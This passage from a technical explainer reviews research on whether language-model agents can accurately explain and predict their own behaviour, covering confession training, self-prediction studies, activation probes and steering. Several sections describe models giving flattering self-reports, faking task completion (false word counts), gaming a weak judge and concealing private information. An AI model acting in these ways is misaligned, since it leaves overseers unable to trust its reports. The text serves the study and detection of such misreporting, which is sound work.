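| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better than outsiders' in all five families, and the differences were statistically significant. But outsiders' explanations provided about 88–95% as much benefit. The predictors seem to have been wrong about 30% of the time without an explanation, so the advantage of the models' own explanations is roughly 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of accuracy.

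Mayne and colleagues take this advantage as evidence that models have privileged access to themselves, meaning information that an outside observer lacks. Some of the advantage may come from models that had written out their reasoning first, but Gemma 3 models, which don't do that, had a small advantage too. A model might also explain its own choices better simply because it resembles itself more than it resembles models from other families. A comparison with a closely related model, such as an earlier version, would help separate the effect of similarity from that of privileged access.

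Some explanations mislead predictors, even though explanations help on average. For the models with published figures, between 6% and 15% of explanations left all five predictors wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

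For the follower, the test could go like this:

1. Ask a copy of the follower why it stopped, and ask a model from another family the same question about the same transcript.
2. Write 20 altered situations, for instance with a different landmark or fewer steps left.
3. Have a third model predict the follower's next stroke in each situation, once with no explanation, once with the follower's, and once with the outsider's.
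4. Let copies of the follower act in each situation, and compare the three sets of predictions with what they do.

The copies won't always agree with one another, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models by repeating the questions. Even someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have had a gain of only 78%, compared with the 36% gain from its explanations.

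The experimenter can also ask the follower to predict its own stroke in the altered situations, and again needs to compare those predictions with an outsider's.

### Self-descriptions that fit other models too

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the most thorough comparison of this kind in *Strangers to Themselves*. They asked models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees, and compared the predictions with what the models did.

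The study covers six small and medium-sized models (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3.7-Plus) and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). It tests each larger model with and without written reasoning, for a total of 12 entries. Its nine tests measure accuracy, demographic bias, giving in to pushback, exploiting a faulty scoring scheme, misusing tools, lying under pressure, blackmail and similar harms, and two habits of an airline service agent.

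Each test has many situations, such as school subjects, and the model behaves differently in each. A model that knows itself should be able to tell in which subjects it gives in most often. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates:

| Who or what made the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
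| The model, about capable AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, shown its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, shown the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself, shown the same questions | 0.35 |
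| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Giving a model more information improved predictions of its behaviour, but asking it about itself specifically did not. When the model was shown the exact test questions, its answers about itself predicted its behaviour about as well as its answers about AI agents in general, and less well than other models' answers about themselves. Its answers also fitted other models' behaviour (0.25) nearly as well as its own (0.27).

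Yet the answers were highly repeatable, with a reliability between 0.8 and 0.95, even though they mostly described AI assistants in general.

The one consistent effect of the wording "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On the six tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models that saw only a description put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. When models saw the exact questions, the difference was 9 points.

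Blandfort and Pawar checked how much of the variation in behavior was specific to each model. On the accuracy test, only about 4% of the measurable variation was, since the same subjects are hard for nearly every model, so poor predictions there are only weak evidence about self-knowledge. On the test of whether an airline agent breaks company policy, about 97% was specific to the model, but the models' predictions were poor there too. However, they saw only the opening of each conversation, so part of the difficulty may have been forecasting a long exchange.

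Models showed some signs of self-knowledge. When they had seen the exact questions, their predictions about themselves added a little to what other models' behaviour already predicted (a partial correlation of 0.12), mainly on the tests of bias and pushback. This could still come from reading the questions well. In an earlier round of the study, models also seemed to know themselves better than others on the tests of accuracy and tool misuse, but this advantage almost disappeared on the held-out data. When models were asked to predict a named rival's accuracy, their predictions fitted their own accuracy (0.28) better than the rival's (0.21). Reading a question apparently triggers some of the processing a model would use to answer it, and this affects the prediction whichever model it is about.

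The researchers trained four models to predict features of their next response to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 46% to 74% and Qwen3-30B's from 34% to 70%, but the models' descriptions of their general tendencies barely improved. Training models on the measured rates of their behaviour did improve those descriptions. However, it also changed the behaviour, so a model could partly be describing how it behaved before the training.

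Larger models showed no clear advantage, although the data can't rule out a small one. For anyone running an agent team, it matters more whether the findings apply to the reasons agents give for their actions. Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates over many situations, whereas the follower has to explain one stroke. They suggest that a model's activations may contain information about its response to one prompt but not about its average behaviour over hundreds of prompts. If so, an agent might explain a single action better than it describes its habits, but the study doesn't test this.

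The same controls are easy to apply here. The experimenter can ask the follower "why did you stop at the wall?" and ask another copy of the model why a capable AI agent would stop there. If the two answers predict the follower's later strokes equally well, the experimenter has no reason to treat the follower's answer as inside information.

### Evidence that models have some access to themselves

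Other experiments give models a better chance of showing self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues, as summarised in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained to predict the first model's behaviour. Song and colleagues later tested 21 models and attributed such advantages to similarity, since models predict others better the more alike they are. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic accepts that a model predicts itself best because it has the same learned concepts as the model it is predicting, but concludes that this doesn't require awareness of how it processes a prompt.

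The cause may not matter much to an experimenter who wants accurate predictions. It matters more when the follower explains its stroke, because a model can predict its next move by effectively running through the situation again, without knowing what led to the move.

Some trained models can describe what causes their behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a decision. The models could then report the weights accurately, although they may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing a decision as they made it. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model trained to explain itself explained its current behaviour better than an external model trained for the same job, which scored 78.5%. *Emergent Introspection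 in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) gives the example of models that researchers had trained to take risks. When asked, these models could say that they took risks.

Apparent introspection can also come from clues in the text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes work by Comsa and Shanahan in which a model can report the temperature it used to write a sentence. But a different model that sees only the prompt and the sentence can infer the temperature just as well.

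Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found the same problem in tests that ask models to predict labels derived from their own activations. In one test, the label depended on whether a model's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France outweighed a text claiming that the capital is Rome. Gemma 3 27B predicted one set of these labels with 0.48 accuracy, while a simple classifier that received only numerical encodings of "France" and "Rome" scored 0.57. The model may therefore have relied on the words rather than observing its own state.

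A better test is to change the activations directly. Lindsey did this by adding a pattern that represents a concept, and Claude models could sometimes tell that someone had tampered with them. Because the change isn't in the text, an outside reader can't detect it. But the tampering also makes the model's state unusual, and a model could notice that without knowing why. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four open models often reported tampering in this condition too, even though the instructions told them to distinguish tampering from the prompt's influence. The researchers couldn't repeat the test on the Claude models, so Claude might do better.

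These studies suggest that an agent has some access to its own reasoning, but not enough to justify accepting its explanations without testing them.

### Training models to report their failures

An experimenter can ask an agent whether it followed its instructions, rather than why it acted as it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to answer this question. After the model finished a task, the researchers asked it for a separate report, called a confession. In it, the model listed the instructions it should have followed, judged whether it had met each one, and noted anything it was unsure about.

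Another model scored the confession only for honesty, and the score had no effect on the reward for the task. A model that had cut corners therefore lost no reward by admitting it. In one example, the task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences even though the counts were wrong. In the confession, it admitted that it hadn't met the requirement.

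Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all answers, so the proportion of failures that the model concealed or overlooked depends on how often it broke instructions. That proportion would be about 9% if it broke them in half of its answers and 44% if it broke them in 10%.

The researchers also trained the model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model learned to get high scores without doing the task properly, yet its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the trick was easier than inventing a convincing story. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and reports that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion. A follower that wrongly believes its line is on the correct side would not confess the mistake.

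An experimenter can use the same list of questions with an untrained agent, but shouldn't expect the same honesty. For instance, if the guide in the Map Task says it kept the rule against grid coordinates, the experimenter can check that claim against the message log. If the guide confesses to breaking the rule, the confession still doesn't explain why it did so.

### Reasons to misreport

Training may lead an agent to misdescribe its reasoning even if it could describe it accurately. For example, training on people's ratings may favour answers that please the person asking, such as "I stopped to check with the guide", which sounds more responsible than "I lost track of the route". Blandfort and Pawar found a flattering shift that also suggests this, although they can't fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

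Another pressure is to present a failed task as finished, as in the letter with the false word counts. If the follower's reward depends on completing the route, it may report that the line is complete even though it ran out of steps before finishing.

Agents in competitive games also have a legitimate reason for secrecy. In Shape Factory, a seller that would accept $20 may tell the experimenter that its lowest price is $30 if it thinks buyers could see the answer. The experimenter can test for this by telling one copy of the seller that its answer is private and another that buyers will see it. A difference between the answers suggests that the seller was guarding its price. Matching answers are harder to interpret, because the seller may not believe the promise of privacy.

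Neutral wording avoids adding to these pressures. "What led to your last stroke?" is better than "Did you follow the guide's instruction?", which makes one answer sound like an admission of fault. It also helps to ask the question the same way after successes and failures, so that the agent doesn't take it as a sign that something went wrong.

But rewording a question can't give an agent knowledge it lacks. Blandfort and Pawar asked models only how many behaviours on a list they would engage in, so that the models never had to admit to a particular one. This didn't make the answers better at predicting behaviour. Slang that treated misbehaviour as normal got one model to give informative answers on one test, but didn't work for the other models. Describing the measurement more precisely sometimes made the answers worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite estimated that it would exploit the faulty scoring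 scheme 75% of the time, but its estimate fell to zero once the question specified that this meant choosing wrong answers for points.

Comparing an agent's explanation with the action log can reveal false statements about what happened. If the follower says it stopped after asking the guide about the wall, but the log contains no such message, its claim to have asked is false.

A reason can pass all of these checks and still be false. Suppose the follower says it stopped because it wasn't sure which side of the wall to take, and the log shows that it then asked the guide. It might have stopped for another reason and asked only because it had nothing else to do. To test this, the experimenter can have the guide name the side in advance and see whether copies of the follower still stop.

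## Comparing reports with the model's internal activations

The log can show that the follower reported the wrong side of the wall, but not whether the model had encoded the correct side. An experimenter with access to the model's activations can look for that information by training an activation probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from the activations alone.

### Training an activation probe

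To find out whether the follower's activations encode that its line is on the correct side of the wall, the experimenter can:

1. Run many Map Task sessions on different maps, and save the follower's context each time it is about to choose an action.
2. Run the model on each saved context and record its activations at the last token, where it is about to begin its answer. The model processes text in a stack of layers, so the experimenter records several of them.
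3. Label each moment from the log, with 1 if the line is on the correct side and 0 if it isn't.
4. Fit the classifier on some sessions, use others to choose the layer and settings, and test it on sessions it has never seen.

The last token is a natural place to look because anything that influences the model's next word has to reach that point. If *h* is the list of activations there, the classifier calculates

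Pr(correct side) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Training adjusts only the weights *w* and the constant *b*, not the language model. For a fact with several possible values, such as which of 20 cards an opponent holds, each value gets its own weights and constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

In Llama 3.1 70B, each layer has 8,192 activations per token, so the classifier has 8,192 weights. With that many weights, it can usually fit 1,000 moments perfectly even if the labels are random, so only its accuracy on unseen sessions is informative. As in the earlier prediction tests, all of a session's moments have to go in either the training set or the test set. The test sessions should also use maps that aren't in the training set, or the classifier may just learn which side the line usually ends up on for a particular map.

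The experimenter can label any fact the program records, including facts the agent can't see. Examples are a competitor's specialty and money in Shape Factory, and the clues that only one teammate holds in Hidden Profile. A partner's aim is harder to label unless the experimenter assigned it or wrote the program that plays the partner.

The agent's own reasons have no such record, but the experimenter can label each saved moment using the earlier test, by whether removing the mention of the wall from the guide's message changes the follower's stroke. The experimenter then trains a classifier on the activations to test whether they encode the stroke's dependence on the message.

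### The same facts from activations and from words

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu compared the two kinds of evidence in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*. They used three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, and three games:

- In a repeated game, two players choose A or B at the same time and receive points from a table of payoffs. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer.
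- In a simplified poker game, each of three players gets one card from a deck of 20, and they bet for up to three rounds.
- In The Chameleon, four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word. One of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word and tries to blend in.

The researchers trained classifiers on activations from the moment before the model acted. They also put a question about the same fact to the model, such as which card an opponent was most likely to have, and allowed only a bare answer. These were the results:

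| Hidden fact | Test games | More accurate source |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's probabilities of playing A and B | 800 | Activations |
| Equilibrium of the repeated game | 800 | Activations |
| Opponent's card | 400 | Activations |
| Identity of the chameleon | 230 | Activations |
| Secret word | 230 | Words |

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The model had to find it from the payoffs before anyone had played a round.

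The secret word is an exception because the researchers didn't train a classifier for it. Instead, they measured how closely the activations matched the model's internal encodings of the 16 candidate words. They say an ordinary classifier wouldn't work because the words have no natural order, but classifiers routinely handle unordered options. A more serious obstacle is that each category has its own 16 words, so a classifier trained on some categories would have no output for the words in a new one. This was the only comparison without a trained classifier and the only one in which the verbal answers were better, so training may explain part of the activations' advantage in the other four.

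For Llama, Sobotka and colleagues also trained a similar linear predictor on the raw history of the game, including the actions and payoffs. It predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the classifiers trained on activations, since counting past moves is enough for that. But it predicted the equilibrium no better than chance, while the classifiers did clearly better. A linear predictor can't calculate an equilibrium from a table of payoffs, so the model had evidently done some of the calculation itself. A more flexible predictor trained on the history would be a tougher comparison.

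Activations were a poor source of information about the opponent when the inference took several steps. In another version of the repeated game, the opponent belonged to one of two types, so guessing would be right half the time. When the types differed only in how often they played A (for example, 28% versus 63% of the time), classifiers reading the larger models' activations were right more than 75% of the time. When each type also played differently in red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. It was no better, and sometimes close to chance, when the model had to work out each type's strategy from its payoffs. A more flexible classifier's accuracy fell in the same way, so the activations probably didn't just hold the information in a form that a linear classifier would miss.

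Even a perfect reasoner would make some mistakes here, because a few moves don't settle which type the opponent is. Ilanyan and Jain allowed for this in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, which scored 1,084 beliefs that Llama 3.1 70B stated during two-player poker. They calculated one set of probabilities from the cards alone and another from the cards and the opponent's actions. The model's stated beliefs were slightly closer to the first set, which suggests that it made too little use of the opponent's actions. Decoding beliefs from the model's activations at the same moments would help show whether those beliefs also made too little use of them.

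### Drift over a long game

A decoded belief can be accurate early in a game and respond badly to later evidence. Suppose the opponent is either the type that plays A 28% of the time or the type that plays it 63% of the time. When the opponent plays A, the odds of the second type should rise by a factor of 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. In general, the change in the log odds should be

ln(*π*₂(*a*) / *π*₁(*a*))

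where *π*₁(*a*) and *π*₂(*a*) are the probabilities that each type plays the observed action *a*.

Sobotka and colleagues correlated these ideal changes with the actual changes in the models' beliefs. Early on, decoded beliefs followed the ideal much better than stated beliefs did, and in the repeated game they changed by about the right amount. The correlation for decoded beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of that game, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. The beliefs also changed too little in response to later evidence.

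Some of this decline could come from the classifier, which may be worse at representing very high or low probabilities. But the correlation for stated beliefs fell too, though more slowly for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers could test only through their stated beliefs. Anyone using an activation probe in a 120-step Map Task should therefore check its accuracy separately at the beginning, middle and end.

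### Whether the decoded belief affects the action

The researchers also tried to change the models' beliefs by steering, which means adding a pattern to a model's activations while it runs. They used the classifier's weights, scaled up by a constant, as the pattern. If a model relies on that pattern, steering the model towards "the opponent has a high card" should make it play as it does when the opponent really has one.

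Steering had a weak effect. In the repeated game, it brought the model's choices closer to the target in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was about 50%.

The models may make little use of what they have encoded, or the classifier may have found a pattern that correlates with the fact but isn't the one the model uses. Sobotka and colleagues accept that the model may rely on a broader representation, but argue that it would still be failing to use accurate information that is easy to extract. That is a reasonable criticism of the model's play, but it doesn't establish whether the decoded belief led to the action, which an experimenter checking an agent's report wants to know.

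They also calculated that expected payoffs would rise in about 95% of games if the models always chose the best reply to the decoded strategy in the repeated game. This figure doesn't measure how much the models lose. A model that chooses the better action 99% of the time still earns slightly less on average than one that always chooses it. If every gain counts, however small, the 95% is the share of games in which the decoded belief points to the better action.

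The payoffs are random, so in half of all games one action is better whatever the opponent does, and the model doesn't need a belief about the opponent to choose correctly. In the paper's example prompt, B earns the model 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on what the opponent does, while A earns it 4.2 or 4.4. A player who took the better action in such games and guessed at random in the rest would choose correctly 75% of the time.

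Models can also play well when a belief is hard to decode from their activations. In the version where the opponent's type depended on its payoffs, Llama chose the best reply 94% of the time and Qwen 86%, even though the type was hardest to decode in that version. They may have responded directly to the payoffs and past moves without identifying the type.

### When the question shifts the state

When a model rates its own state, the rating can't be checked against a log. Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, asked small models during ordinary conversations to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, from 0 to 9. To measure each state in the activations, he had a model answer neutral questions under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or sad, and found the direction that separated the two sets of activations. In one Llama model, the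 ratings had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with the activations' positions along these directions, measured before the model was asked for a rating.

The revised version, *Don't Ask*, which Martorell wrote with Bianchi, reaches a much less favourable conclusion. It covers eight models with up to 27 billion parameters and 100 ten-turn conversations with each. The analysis removes trends over each conversation and compares turns within the same conversation, so part of the earlier correlation may have come from those trends or from differences between conversations.

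In the revised study, activations from before the question explained an average of 1.0% of the variation in ratings within a conversation across all 32 combinations of model and state. Activations from after the question, where the answer begins, explained 8.4%. Among the combinations where the link was positive and statistically significant, the averages were 2.0% and 13.6%.

Asking the question changed the measured state. The researchers compared the activations at the start of the answer with those at the start of the model's next ordinary reply, and the two typically differed by 3.1 standard deviations. Asking how long the last response had been moved the happiness measurement about as far as asking about happiness did, so the effect seems to come from being asked for a rating on any subject.

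Adding a question creates new activations without altering those the model has already computed for the earlier text, and the rating seems to depend mainly on the new ones. In one Llama model, steering the activations before the question barely changed the ratings for three of the four states, though it moved the earlier measurements by 9 to 16 standard deviations. Steering from the question onwards had most or all of the effect of steering throughout. Asking the models how they had felt while writing their last response hardly helped.

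Ratings and activations sometimes moved in opposite directions. Between the first and tenth turns, the average happiness rating rose by 0.70 points, while the activation measurement taken before the question fell by 0.63 standard deviations. A state's rating was also often more closely related to the activation measurement of a different state than to its own.

Even the stronger link after the question may overstate how much we can learn from the ratings, because the activations at that point may already encode the number the model is about to write. The measurement may also reflect how happy the text sounds. The results come from only one wording of the question, and the model was not allowed to reason before answering.

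They may not carry over to every kind of rating. *Don't Ask* describes work by Kumaran and colleagues in which a model forms a representation of its confidence while answering a question and keeps it until someone asks. So a follower's rating of its confidence in its line could be more trustworthy than its happiness rating. To test this, the experimenter can record activations from the saved context, then add the question to a copy of that context and compare the rating with the earlier recording.

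### What a mismatch means

Suppose an activation probe identifies the correct side of the wall 85% of the time, while the follower's answers are right 65% of the time. This gap doesn't establish that the follower knows more than it admits, because the same activations may predict its wrong answers just as well. If they do, an experimenter who calls only the correct answer the follower's belief has chosen it because it is correct. Sobotka and colleagues found that classifiers could usually decode what a model would say about a hidden fact more easily than the fact itself.

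Much of the gap may come from training. The classifier learned from labelled examples, whereas the follower got no feedback on its answers. In the poker experiment, the classifier could learn from 1,300 hands how these players bet with each card, while the model had only the current hand.

The follower's verbal answers may contain the information even when a fixed cut-off fails to detect it. Suppose the follower gives a probability of 0.9 whenever its line is on the correct side and 0.7 whenever it isn't. If the experimenter counts anything above 0.5 as "correct side", every line on the wrong side is misclassified. A classifier trained on the stated probabilities would put the cut-off at 0.8 and make no mistakes. A fair comparison therefore fits a classifier to the verbal answers, using the same training sessions as the classifier for activations. The experimenter can also put some labelled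 examples in the follower's context. If either change closes the gap in accuracy between the verbal answers and the activations, the follower had the information.

Alternatively, the model may encode the correct side but not use it. Steering can test this if the experimenter also steers along random directions by the same amount, since any large enough push may change the output. Martorell and Bianchi tried this with the smallest Llama model. For three of the four states, most of the 20 random directions moved the rating more than the trained direction did.

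The experimenter can also compare the decoded and stated probabilities without steering, by applying Yamin and colleagues' first test to both. The test measures how much information the follower's action adds about the line once the probability is known. If the action adds less to the decoded probability than to the stated one on unseen sessions, that is some evidence that the decoded probability is closer to what the follower acts on.

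The ban on reasoning may also be responsible. The models in the main experiment had to state an equilibrium immediately, without reasoning first, and they did worse than if they had always given the average answer. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reason before answering, and their stated beliefs were much more accurate in almost all cases. An experimenter can measure this effect by asking one copy of the model to answer immediately and letting another reason first.

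If the follower reasons before reporting its beliefs but not before drawing, its report may be more accurate than the beliefs it used while drawing. It should therefore answer under the same conditions in which it acts. Smolin and Wilder found that beliefs may change during reasoning, so when an agent reasons before acting, the experimenter can record activations before and after the reasoning.

### Who can use this method

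Training an activation probe requires a model whose activations the experimenter can record. Outsiders can't do this for two of CollabSim's four models, GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. For small models, the equipment doesn't have to be expensive. Martorell and Bianchi ran their measurements on two workstations, using compressed versions of models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Outsiders could feed a closed agent's transcript into an open model and decode the open model's activations. But this would show what the open model encodes about the game, which may differ from what the agent encoded. To study the closed agent itself, outsiders have to rely on behavioural tests, such as editing its context or checking whether its actions reveal more than its reports.

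Sobotka and colleagues ran one such test on GPT-5.4 mini, comparing its payoffs with what it would have earned by always choosing the best reply to its stated belief about the opponent. Acting on that belief would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. Adding a third action made its choices less consistent with its reports, so a closed agent that passes in a simple game needs testing again in a harder one.
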